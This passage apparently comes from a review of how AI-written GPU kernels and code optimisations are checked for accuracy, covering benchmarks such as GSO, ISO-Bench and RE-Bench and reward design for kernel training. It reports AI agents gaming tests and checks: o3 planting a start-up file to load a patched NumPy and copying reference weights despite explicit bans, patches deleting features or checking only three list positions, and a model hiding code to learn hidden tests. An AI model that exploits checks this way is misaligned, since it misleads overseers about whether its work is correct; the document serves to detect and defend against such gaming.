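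Nobody has yet explained how the tiny first difference is related to the error of 0.80 at the end. Accumulated rounding seems unlikely to be the whole cause, because BF16 rounds about 65,000 times more coarsely than FP32, yet the two kernels did almost exactly the same damage in both formats. A fault that appears only at certain sizes or in certain layers would fit these results better. Publishing the largest error at each of the 72 operations would show where the output first goes badly wrong.

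### Adding errors of a known size

Real kernels differ in many ways at once, so Wang and colleagues also ran 6,928 tests with artificial errors. They kept the original kernel and added a small random positive or negative number to each element of its output. They varied the largest permitted error from 0.0000001 to 0.0001 in FP32, and up to 0.01 in the two 16-bit formats.

The same size of error had very different effects in different parts of a model. These are the results for Gemma-4-12B on MMLU in FP16, with errors of up to 0.01:

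| Operation | Negative flips | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after attention | 53.0% | −47.0 |
| Attention softmax | 12.8% | −7.9 |
| Linear layers | 1.9% | −1.2 |
| Output layer | 0% | 0 |

Errors in the normalisation changed 73.6% of all outputs, while errors in the output layer changed none. Position in the model probably explains much of this difference. The normalisation runs in every layer, so its errors pass through all the later layers and add up. The output layer runs once, at the end, and an error of 0.01 in each score can reverse the order of two options only if their scores are within about 0.02 of each other. For softmax, an error of 0.01 can also be larger than the outputs themselves. A single tolerance therefore cannot protect all operations equally, and even the tolerances that Sarkar calibrates for each operation do not depend on where in a model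 the kernel will run.

Larger errors usually changed more outputs, but not always. In 670 of 1,299 combinations of model, operation, dtype and dataset, the share of changed outputs fell at least once as the errors grew. Most of these decreases were tiny, and only 60 combinations had a decrease of more than 1 percentage point. In one speech recogniser, making the errors ten times larger reduced the number of changed transcripts from 87 to 73 out of 256 (34.0% to 28.5%). The study used only one random seed, so some of the decreases may be due to chance.

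Random errors also simulate bugs poorly. The output layer of Gemma-4-12B looked completely safe in the table, but half of the 18 real kernel replacements in that layer reduced the model's accuracy by more than 1 point. A real kernel's errors can be much larger on actual data than in its own test, and they can all be in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

Wang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the artificial errors to predict which real kernels would change too many answers. Depending on the limits they set, it flagged between 61% and 91% of the kernels that reduced accuracy by more than 0.5 points. The model can help decide which kernels to examine first, but it misses too many bad ones to be the only test.

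### Building an accuracy check

An accuracy check must run the model with the original kernel and with the new one, keeping everything else the same. The software that runs the model can affect accuracy more than a kernel does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested the same model weights in six such programs, always choosing the most probable next word. One model scored 78.5% on GSM8K in one program and 61.9% in another, partly because of different default settings. Someone who changed both the program and the kernel could wrongly blame the kernel for a 16.6-point loss.

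Speed and accuracy should also be measured on the same build. In *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026), one classifier scored 93.9% on validation images when it ran in FP32 on a server. The faster FP16 version on a small device scored only 88.0% on the test images. An FP32 version on the device matched the server's accuracy almost exactly but took 2.5 times as long as the FP16 version. Quoting the server's accuracy alongside the FP16 version's speed would therefore overstate how accurate the faster version is.

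The check should store every answer as well as the average, so that it can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. For generated text, comparing whole answers is often too strict because one early difference changes the rest. Oliaro and colleagues instead give both versions the original model's text up to each point and compare only the next word each version chooses.

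The test program should check for NaN and infinity before calculating a score. This takes little compute and quickly catches the most dramatic failures. In the Gemma FP16 case, 84% of the questions produced an invalid score, so testing three randomly chosen questions would have had a 99.6% chance of exposing the fault.

An accuracy test must also confirm that the new kernel ran. Otherwise, a model that silently falls back on PyTorch, like the MobileNetV1 program whose custom function was never called, will show no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues logged every use of the replaced operation and discarded any run that used the original kernel.

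Finally, evaluators should fix the acceptable loss before anyone sees the results, since they may be tempted to relax a limit that a very fast kernel has just missed. Oliaro and colleagues base their limit on a noise run, which repeats the original model in a fresh process to measure how much its outputs vary. A candidate gets full marks for a request if its difference from the original is within the range that covers 95% of the noise. Beyond that range, the mark falls steadily, reaching zero at a difference of 0.5, on a scale where an unrelated output would score about 1. The model passes if its average mark is at least 0.9.

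That rule is fairly lenient. If the noise limit is 0.02, a candidate can differ from the original by 0.068 on every request and still pass. For a language model, this means choosing a different next word about once in every 15. The rule works well for detecting broken models, but someone who needs answers to stay the same should use a stricter one.

### Sampling error with 1,000 questions

A small test cannot measure a small loss. If a model's true accuracy is 67%, the standard error of its score on 1,000 questions is

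√(0.67 · 0.33 ÷ 1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 points

If the two runs used different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of a single run, or 2.1 points. A real loss of 4 points could then be mistaken for chance variation.

Using the same questions for both runs makes the test much more sensitive, because questions that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, add no noise. Kübler and colleagues show that if the kernel is harmless, the standard error depends only on how many answers switch between right and wrong:

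standard error = √(share of answers that switched ÷ number of questions)

If 20 of 1,000 answers switch, this is 0.45 points. If 100 switch, it is 1 point.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test. It uses only the answers that switched between right and wrong. If the kernel is harmless, each switch is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many losses as the check found.

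| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy change (points) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.1% |
| 15 | 5 | −1.0 | 2.1% |
| 55 | 45 | −1.0 | 18.4% |

At the usual 5% threshold, the kernels in the first two rows fail and the one in the third row passes, although it lost as much accuracy as the one in the second. A pass means only that the test found no clear evidence of harm, so a check with few questions would pass almost any kernel.

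A safer check requires evidence that the kernel's accuracy loss is small. If the limit is a loss of 1 percentage point, the check could add 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss and accept the kernel only if the total is below 1. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions. If ten answers change from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, the total is 0 + 0.74, so the kernel passes. If 50 change each way, the total is 0 + 1.64, and the kernel fails even though the measured accuracy did not change. Settling the second case would require more questions.

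### Cost and blind spots

Running the test questions takes most of the compute. Kübler and colleagues used 20,282 questions to detect a loss of 0.29 points in Llama 3.3 70B, and about 4.2% of the answers switched. At that rate, a test needs roughly 29,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 points. The original kernel's results can be reused, but each new candidate needs its own run through the whole model.

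Removing questions whose answers almost never change can reduce this computation. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the set by nearly half and kept 86% to 89% of the switches that two compressed versions of the model caused. The ten extra runs are worthwhile only for a team that expects to test many kernels.

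A rare fault can still go undetected. If none of 1,000 answers changes, the true rate of change could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 answers in a million. The fault may also affect inputs missing from the test set, such as very long documents or text in another language.

Accuracy on exam questions also doesn't measure other important behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Pape and colleagues found that the success rate of prompts designed to get harmful answers from one model varied by 8.9 points between programs. A team that relies on a model to refuse such requests should include them in its check.

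Later steps can hide a bug from a test that checks only final answers. *MKEvolve* (2026) planted five bugs in an attention block and checked only the block's final output. A tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct result, while 0.01 missed two of the bugs. The missed bugs might matter on other inputs, so an accuracy check should come after the kernel's own tests, not replace them.

Testing one kernel at a time, as Wang and colleagues did, also misses faults that appear only when kernels are combined. Oliaro and colleagues found 71 winning whole-layer kernels that were correct when the smaller operations inside them used the original code. When they also used the AI systems' kernels for those operations, 26 of the 71 (37%) gave wrong results. The last check before release therefore has to run with all the new kernels in place, on the hardware and at the batch sizes that the model will use.

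## Optimising whole codebases: GSO, ISO-Bench and RE-Bench

AI agents also speed up whole programs, where they often have to find the slow code themselves. An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. It produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the existing code. A large library has no single reference output, so evaluators run tests or compare the program's behaviour with an earlier version's. A patch can pass these checks and still break something they don't cover.

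### Matching an expert's patch in GSO

GSO (Global Software Optimization; Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks from ten open-source projects. More than two thirds come from NumPy and pandas, two Python libraries for working with data. The researchers found tasks by searching each project's history for commits (recorded changes) that made the code faster. A language model wrote performance tests for each commit, and the researchers kept commits that gave the same outputs as before and a clear speedup on several tests.

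The agent receives the code from before the commit and one performance test. The evaluation also runs tests that the agent has not seen. A patch succeeds if it passes every correctness check and reaches at least 95% of the speed of the expert's version.

Some of the correctness checks are weak. Shetty and colleagues print an example test that replaces words in the lines of a book and in 1,000 random strings, but compares only the shape of the result and its first five entries. A patch that processed only the first five strings and returned the rest unchanged would pass this test, though another test for the same task might catch it.

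SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark with 498 tasks, instead checks correctness with a selection of the project's existing tests, according to *PerfAgent* (2026). Those tests are more likely to cover features next to the one being optimised, because developers wrote them to protect the whole library.

In May 2025, the best agent solved fewer than 5% of the GSO tasks. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the public ranking with 41.2%, according to Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*

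### What HackDetector flagged

In November 2025, two of GSO's developers published a study of patches that exploit the benchmark (Shetty and Jain, 2025). They built HackDetector, which gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and criteria for telling an improvement from an exploit. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict.

HackDetector flagged about 30% of all attempts by recent models. Of all attempts, 18% passed the correctness tests but were still flagged, so the tests rejected only about two fifths of the flagged patches. For OpenAI's o3, 30% of attempts passed the tests but were flagged.

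The 18% is a share of all attempts, including those that failed the tests, so the share among passing patches must be higher. For example, if 60% of attempts passed, HackDetector would have flagged 30% of the passing patches.

Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand but did not publish an error rate. The percentages therefore measure how often GPT-5 flagged a patch, and some of those flags may be wrong.

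Several of the flagged patches used memoisation, storing a function's result and returning it when the same arguments come up again. This is often good engineering, but it can make a repeated test meaningless. An early version of GSO's tests called functions several times with the same arguments to get steadier timings, and models wrote patches that stored the outputs. Doing so can cut the total time of ten identical calls by almost 90%, although the first call is no faster. Shetty and colleagues moved the repetitions outside the test script and dropped tasks that a simple cache could solve.

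Other patches deleted features. Pydantic, a library that checks data against declared types, records each new class in a module so that Python's pickle tool can save objects of that class. To find the right module, the old code examined the entire chain of active function calls, while the expert's version looked up only the call it needed. A Gemini model instead removed the registration step. Creating a class became very fast, but saving an object of that class then failed with an error, which GSO's tests did not check for.

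The model o3 tampered with the test environment. It added a file that Python runs at start-up. The file made the test load a separate, preinstalled copy of NumPy with a faster function inserted, so the test never ran the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

### A check of three numbers

A patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how code can fit the test inputs without mentioning them. The task came from Hugging Face's Datasets library, which lets users select rows of a table by number. If the row numbers are consecutive, the library can take a single slice, which is about 100 times faster than collecting the rows one at a time. The hard part is checking quickly whether the numbers are consecutive.

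The expert's patch compares every number in the list with the number expected at that position. Claude's patch looks at three positions only: the first, the middle and the last. Suppose a user asks for rows

0, 1, 2, 7, 4

The list has five entries and starts at 0, so a consecutive list would have 2 in the middle and 4 at the end. Both match, so the patch treats the list as consecutive and returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The user gets row 3 instead of row 7, with no error message.

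GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists. Random lists almost never expose the fault. If the numbers are drawn independently from a table with a million rows, the middle and last entries each have at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching those of a consecutive list, so both match less than once in a trillion lists. A nearly consecutive list is a much better test. If rows 10 and 20 are swapped in a list of 1,000 consecutive rows, the three positions the patch checks are unchanged, so it returns those two rows in the wrong order.

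HackDetector's developers call this a hack, but the patch could also be a careless attempt at a faster check. It is wrong either way, because the library is supposed to return the rows the user asked for.

### What the 95% speed target filters out

When Shetty and Jain counted only patches that reached 95% of the expert's speed, HackDetector flagged just 1% to 5% of attempts. Part of the reason is the way GSO averages the tests. It divides the expert's time by the agent's time on each test and takes the harmonic mean:

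harmonic mean = number of tests ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + …)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are these ratios. Suppose the expert makes all four tests of a task five times faster. A shortcut makes one test 50 times faster and leaves the other three as they were. Relative to the expert, its ratios are 10, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their arithmetic mean is 2.65, which looks like a clear win, but the harmonic mean is only 0.26. A shortcut that works on one kind of input therefore fails unless the other tests are fast too.

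The speed target doesn't rule out a wrong patch that is fast on every test. A strict target favours Claude's three-number check, because the check does less work than the expert's full comparison. It also favours deleting a slow feature.

When scores are low, exploits matter even if they add only a few percentage points. If 3 points of a model's 7% score came from exploits, removing them would cut the score almost in half. When GSO's developers removed flagged patches from the scores, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

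The speed target also depends on the machine. GSO originally required the expert's patch to make each selected test at least 1.2 times faster, with a slightly lower limit for tasks that had few tests. Chen and colleagues ran the expert patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine, and only 39 of the 102 patches met this requirement every time. GSO measures the AI's patch and the expert's on the same machine, which removes much of the problem. But if the expert's patch gains only 4% on a particular machine, the unchanged program reaches 96% of the patched program's speed and meets the target.

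### Speed and the intended bottleneck in ISO-Bench

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents speed up a program by fixing the problem they were asked to fix. Its 54 tasks come from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models on servers. Each task describes a bottleneck without giving the solution, and the target is again an expert's patch.

The benchmark measures either how quickly the server starts responding or how much work it completes per second, and counts the agent's patch as fast if it is no more than 5% behind the expert's. Separately, an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the two patches and decides whether the agent changed the same part of the program as the expert, or a closely related part.

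Nangia and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and an open-source agent called TRAE, which they ran with two different models.

| Agent and codebase | Tasks | Fast patches | Fast patches that missed the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, vLLM | 39 | 22 | 4 |
| Codex CLI, vLLM | 39 | 13 | 5 |
| TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5, vLLM | 39 | 13 | 2 |
| TRAE with GPT-5, vLLM | 39 | 8 | 1 |
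| Claude Code, SGLang | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| The other three agents, SGLang | 45 | 37 | 0 |

Of the 100 fast patches, 15 missed the intended bottleneck. Nangia and colleagues call these lucky wins. Much more often, in 98 of the 216 attempts, the agent worked on the right code but produced a patch that was too slow or did not run.

A lucky win can still be correct and useful, for example when a patch ignores the task description but speeds up another part of the server without changing its answers. Some of the 15 may also have gained nothing, since a program with no improvement counts as fast when the expert's own gain is below about 5%.

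To check correctness, the researchers ran the served model on standard test questions before and after applying each fast patch. Accuracy stayed within the permitted range for all 85 patches that had addressed the bottleneck. One of the fast patches that had not addressed it, written by TRAE, matched the expert's speed on the language model Bamba-9B but reduced accuracy from 32% to 0%.

Nangia and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent replacing code that kept a tensor's existing size with code that set a fixed, precomputed size. They describe lucky wins as prone to reward hacking, but this one looks more like an ordinary bug, similar to the shape errors in single kernels. Their explanation seems incomplete, because the PyTorch operation involved normally raises an error if the stated size conflicts with the real one. The accuracy test detected the failure without requiring a diagnosis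 of its cause.

The judgement about bottlenecks is less reliable than the accuracy test because it comes from a single AI judge, and nobody has compared that judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers.

### Copying the trained model in RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's collection of research engineering tasks for AI agents. In one task, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data). The faster script has to produce nearly the same model as the original. The scoring program adds up the absolute differences between the new model's weights and those of a reference model, and accepts the result if the total is below 5.3.

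The reference model was on the machine, so an agent could copy its weights into the output folder and skip the training. The copied weights had zero difference from the reference and took a tiny fraction of the time to produce. In 2025, METR reported that o3 exploited this task in almost every run. Sakana's kernel tests had a similar weakness, because the correct answer was still in memory when the candidate kernel ran.

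An engineer later repeated the task ten times with o3, and an AI judge classed all ten runs as reward hacking. To test whether unclear instructions were the cause, the engineer tried adding a sentence that forbade copying the reference model, and also tried completely rewriting the instructions to repeat the ban and set out the steps of a genuine optimisation. Neither change made a difference.

A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number of flagged runs to three out of ten. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, although the engineer had checked the judge on only a few examples. When the engineer presented the task as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning, o3 went back to copying.

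A better defence is for the evaluator to run the submitted script on different training data and compare the result with a reference model trained on the same data. Weights copied from the old reference would then be far from the correct ones. This takes one more training run but doesn't rely on the agent following instructions.

These results are from 2025, and o3 is no longer a leading model, but newer models still exploit software tasks. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

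METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It did not report a separate result for the training-script task, so how often current models copy the reference remains unknown.

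### When a legitimate optimisation looks like cheating

Code specialised for one workload can be sound engineering or an exploit, as can a kernel written for a single shape. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) treats the distinction as a case-by-case decision.

One of HackDetector's examples is debatable. GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for FP16 numbers by computing every possible answer once and then looking the answers up in a table. FP16 has only 65,536 codes, so the table is complete and its answers should be correct. Lookup tables are a standard technique, and using one is not by itself a reason to reject the patch. The patch is faulty because it replaced NumPy's own function object with an ordinary Python function. A program that uses `np.exp.at`, which NumPy normally supports, would stop with an error.

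*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a blog post by a participant in a METR kernel-writing challenge, describes a clearer false accusation. The participant added a common Triton setting that overlaps memory loading with computation. The kernel passed the correctness tests and the AI reviewer described it as legitimate in its written review, but the system still marked it as reward hacking and barred it from the ranking. The kernel was slightly slower than the participant's earlier version. This is a single case, and the contradiction suggests a fault in how the software turned the review into a verdict.

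### How often AI judges are wrong

AI judges detect cheating well when the task is clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used GPT-5 to judge 308 solutions to programming contest problems. Among 290 solutions to clearly specified problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one as cheating, a program with an adjustable parameter, and missed no known cases. Among 18 solutions to ambiguous problems, such as those where the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, it wrongly flagged two and missed two. People read every flagged solution but only some of the others, so GPT-5 may have missed more cases.

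Patches to large projects are harder to judge than short contest programs. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared an AI judge with the consensus of human raters on whether such patches were valid. The judge disagreed with the consensus on 25 patches, and in 22 of these cases it accepted a patch the raters had agreed was invalid. The raters had at first disagreed among themselves on 14 of those 22.

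Adding a second model as a judge helps less than it seems to. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. On 25 deliberately difficult cases that people also labelled, each judge matched the human label in 19. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, and their shared verdict matched the human label in 18.

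Majority voting has the same limit. HackDetector asks the same model about the same files each time, so a misunderstanding is likely to recur in every vote. If the errors were independent, a vote of five would reduce a 20% error rate to about 6%.

The share of flags that are false also depends on how common exploits are, even if the judge consistently catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest patches.

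| Exploits among 1,000 patches | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 162 | 41 | 20% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

Exploits are probably rarer among patches that have already passed strict tests. A judge with these error rates would then flag more legitimate patches than exploits, so deducting points for every flag would be unfair.

### Turning a flag into a test

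A judge's explanation usually suggests an experiment that would test it. For the Datasets patch, the test is to request rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4; for Pydantic, to save an object; and for o3's start-up file, to print which copy of NumPy the test has loaded. If the result differs from the original program's, the finding no longer depends on the judge's opinion.

Checking for suspected overfitting also requires a speed test. *PERFOPT-Bench* proposes replacing the test data with equivalent data and measuring the speedup again. A speedup that depends on memorising the original inputs would disappear, while a genuine one should mostly remain.

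These experiments have to be run, because judges can also be wrong about whether a new test works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used language models to write tests meant to block known exploits in coding tasks. In one configuration, an AI judge found that the new tests blocked every exploit in seven of eight tasks. Running the tests confirmed this for only one task, though some tests and exploits would not run. In another configuration, 65 of 105 AI-written tests rejected the known correct solution. A confirming test should therefore pass on the trusted version and fail on the suspicious patch.

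People still have to judge cases where the task doesn't specify which behaviour matters. If nobody has specified whether a faster function must keep an obscure option, a test can detect that the option is missing but can't determine whether that is acceptable.

Benchmark designers can reduce such disputes by specifying the required behaviour in advance. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 32 scientific and other computing programs that run on CPUs. Agents have eight hours and a public test they can run repeatedly. A separate program then rebuilds the submission and runs it, typically on four private inputs. It checks that all required output is present and, if the task requires it, that the submission can resume from a saved state in a new process.

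The researchers tested these checks with 14 prepared versions of two programs. All the valid versions passed and all eight invalid ones failed. Four of the invalid versions contained faulty attention code that had passed when tested on its own and failed only when the whole application ran.

In November 2026, 472 of 512 submissions (92%) from 16 current agents passed. A provider's safety system had stopped three of the 40 failed runs. The two leading agents sped up at least 22 of the 32 programs by a factor of two or more, with correct results on the private inputs. The prepared faulty versions covered only two programs, so the checks for the other 30 could still miss errors.

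## Search and training that reward speed

Benchmarks usually score finished programs, but in training and automated search the score also affects what the AI system writes next. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write programs like those that scored well. Evolutionary search leaves the model unchanged but prompts it to improve the best program so far. Picking the fastest of many candidates already favours programs with undetected errors. Over many rounds, a system can also copy such an error into later programs and refine it.

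### How Kevin rewards a kernel

*Kevin* (July 2025) describes how researchers from Stanford University and the company Cognition AI trained QwQ-32B, an open-weight language model, on 180 KernelBench tasks. Half came from Level 1 and half from Level 2. Each kernel the model wrote received the score

S = 0.3 + (baseline time ÷ kernel time) if it passed the correctness test

S = 0 if it failed

A correct kernel that matches PyTorch's speed therefore scores 1.3, and the score has no upper limit. The researchers chose the 0.3 bonus for correctness after trial runs. A bonus of 1 made the model concentrate on correct kernels and explore speed less, and with no bonus the reward soon stopped rising. They also tried rewarding code that merely compiled, and the model learned to write kernels that compiled but were often wrong.

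During training, the model has four attempts at each task and sees the result of one before starting the next. Since a failed attempt can lead to a good kernel, each attempt also earns part of the later scores:

R₁ = S₁ + 0.4 · S₂ + 0.16 · S₃ + 0.064 · S₄

If the first kernel is wrong and the second is correct and twice as fast as PyTorch, the first still receives a reward of at least 0.4 · 2.3 = 0.92. Under the same rule, an undetected false 100× result on the fourth attempt scores 100.3 and adds 40.1 to the reward for the third attempt, 16.0 to the second and 6.4 to the first. Training then reinforces the steps that led to the error as well as the error itself.

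### Shortcuts and rules against them

Training compares each reward with the others for the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes similar code more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a weak model writes 16 kernels, of which 15 are wrong and score 0, and one just calls PyTorch and scores 1.3. The PyTorch kernel's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, while the others get about −0.26 each. The model learns to call PyTorch because nothing else has earned a reward.

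In early experiments with a smaller model, the Kevin team often saw programs that relied on PyTorch instead of a working custom kernel. Some copied the PyTorch reference. Others put a faulty CUDA kernel inside a `try` block and switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed. A third kind defined a custom kernel, then replaced it with an empty class that inherited everything from the reference.

Moving to the stronger QwQ-32B reduced the problem but did not end it. On Level 2 tasks, the model wrote custom code for easy steps such as ReLU and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. In response, the researchers gave zero reward to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made network operations or contained the words `try`, `except` or `pass`.

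These shortcuts return correct values but don't teach the model to write kernels, which is the purpose of the training. The team also found that incomplete kernels could pass by reusing leftover memory, as in the Sakana case, and fixed this by running the candidate first.

Searching for forbidden words takes little compute, but it can reject harmless code and miss a PyTorch operation called from the program's C++ code. A rule that only requires a custom kernel is also easy to satisfy. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* lists six kinds of shortcut that appeared in training. In one, the program runs PyTorch's own operation and passes the result through a custom kernel that only copies it. In another, custom kernels add zeros and multiply by ones.

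After training, Kevin solved 82% of 100 tasks it had not seen, compared with 56% for the original model. Each model had 16 separate runs of eight attempts per task, and a task counted as solved if any of the 128 kernels passed. A single run succeeded on 46% of tasks on average, up from 11%. The mean speedup rose from 0.53× to 1.10×, with unsolved tasks counted as zero.

A version trained on single attempts also reached 82%, but its mean speedup was only 0.85×. Training on several attempts therefore improved speed more than correctness. Both results come from tests on random inputs of a single size per task, as in KernelBench.

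### Partial credit and capped speed

Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, use a different reward. A program that does not compile gets −3. One that compiles but fails some tests gets

−2 · (share of tests failed)

Code that passes every test gets the base-2 logarithm of its speedup, limited to between −0.5 and 4, so doubling the speed adds 1 point, up to a maximum at 16×. Unsteady running times incur a small penalty, and a separately trained network adds a score for features of the code, such as how it reads memory. The following comparison leaves out the penalty, the network's score and Kevin's credit for later attempts.

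| Kernel | Kevin's reward | Reward from Mahmud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2× | 2.3 | 1 |
| Wrong but passes, 100× | 100.3 | 4 |
| Fails one test in ten | 0 | −0.2 |
| Correct, 0.5× | 0.8 | −0.5 |

Kevin's formula gives the false result 44 times the reward of the correct 2× kernel, while the capped formula gives it four times the reward. The cap has another effect when training compares rewards within a group. Suppose a model writes 16 kernels: seven that fail one test in ten, eight correct ones at 2×, and one false 100× result.

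| Kernel | Advantage with Kevin's reward | Advantage with the capped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails one test in ten | −0.31 | −0.83 |
| Correct, 2× | −0.21 | 0.32 |
| Wrong but passes, 100× | 3.87 | 3.21 |

The uncapped result raises the group average so much that the correct kernels fall below it, and training then discourages them almost as strongly as the wrong ones. With the cap, training encourages the correct kernels. But it encourages the false kernel most under either formula, so a cap reduces the harm but does not replace a better correctness test.

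The partial credit can also rank an incorrect kernel above a correct one. A kernel that fails one test in ten scores −0.2, while a correct kernel at half the baseline's speed scores −0.5. With ten tests, any correct kernel slower than 0.87× the baseline's speed scores lower than one that fails a single test. AlphaEvolve is Google's system for evolving programs with language models, and Google Cloud's guide for its users, *Reward hacking prevention*, warns of a similar problem. If the penalty for breaking a constraint is too small, the search may find programs that score higher by breaking it.

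Other designs mostly avoid this by leaving a larger gap between the scores of correct and incorrect kernels. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes a search that scores a correct kernel by the natural logarithm of its speedup, a wrong one at −2 and a crash at −3. A correct kernel then ranks below a wrong one only if it runs at less than 0.14 times the baseline's speed. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 points for compiling, another 1 for correctness and up to 1.5 for speed, with the maximum at a 4× speedup. A wrong kernel can never outrank a correct one under that rule.

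Some systems still use uncapped speed rewards. *K-Search* (2026) scores a correct kernel at 100 times its speedup and an incorrect one at zero. In *StitchCUDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards based only on correctness and speed encourage shortcuts. Their reward is capped, includes another model's assessment of the code, and falls to zero if the program contains a serious exploit. Using an AI judge can stop shortcuts that pass every test, but the judge's mistakes also affect training.

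### A fast branch and a neglected one

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tests what happens when a search is given only some of the settings a kernel must support. Of its 22 tasks for Apple GPUs, 12 involve cryptography and 10 are scientific calculations from an earlier benchmark, *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026).

Each search starts from a working kernel and lasts 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 proposes a new version. The test program runs it on a few configurations, usually three, which specify the input size and other settings. The program keeps the new version if its results are correct on all of them and its average speed score is better. After the last round, Gallego tests the final kernel on a configuration not used in the search.

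In 53 of 65 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of these 53 kernels (30%) either missed the same 5% threshold or gave wrong results.

| Why the gain did not carry over | Kernels |
|---|---|
| The code favoured the visible settings and was correct but slow elsewhere | 9 |
| A branch that the search never ran gave wrong results | 2 |
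| The method suited only the visible data's size or distribution | 3 |
| The hardware left almost no room for improvement | 2 |

Only two of the 53 winning kernels, about 4%, returned wrong results. The 30% mainly measures speed gains limited to the visible settings. Gallego used an AI model to classify the failures and reviewed its decisions. A second AI grader, working separately, chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases, so the divisions between categories are approximate.

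One of the wrong kernels draws random samples from a probability distribution with a variable number of dimensions. The search tested 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a specialised version for each and used the 32-dimension version for any other number. The kernel ran 10.6 times faster than the original on the visible settings. The held-out test used 24 dimensions, so the kernel ran the 32-dimension code on 24-dimensional data and produced wrong samples. A few extra test sizes, like the boundary shapes used for tensor code, could have exposed this error during the search.

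The other wrong kernel does arithmetic in one of two number systems, depending on a setting. Every visible configuration used the first system, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made that branch 36.5 times faster. In the branch for the second system, a constant of about 9 billion was off by 5. No test in the search ran that branch, so the error went unpenalised and stayed in the code through each improvement to the first branch. GPT-5.5's kernel had the right constant in the second branch and was still 27.2 times faster on the held-out test.

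A kernel can also favour the visible settings without an explicit branch, so searching the code for suspicious conditions would not reveal the problem. Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine that each thread used three times in the visible configurations. This made the kernel 2.10 times faster. The held-out configuration used the routine 15 times per thread, so the GPU ran out of its fastest storage and the kernel ran at 0.34 times its original speed.

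Gallego did not tell any model to exploit the test, but did explain how the score worked and require kernels to read settings such as the number of dimensions at run time. The kernels did so, then chose a branch based on the value. Programmers often specialise code this way, so "gaming" is a harsh word for the slow branches. However, the two incorrect kernels clearly broke the requirement to support other settings.

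Gallego did not vary the amount of repeated selection, so the study does not show how much of this behaviour came from it. Models may write the same branches on their first attempt. Gallego repeated three of the searches with Opus 4.7. One again produced a successful kernel, and another did not reproduce an apparent win. The third again produced a kernel that was fast on the visible settings but ran at 0.89 times the original speed on the held-out setting, although different code was responsible.

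### Searches of 100 steps

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers longer searches. Researchers at Weco AI ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for 100 steps per task in two settings.

| Setting | Tasks | Visible score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 43 | Speed of the kernel on its own | Training speed of whole models that use the kernel |
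| ALE-Bench, contest problems such as scheduling and packing | 10 | Result on a limited set of cases | Result on the full hidden set |

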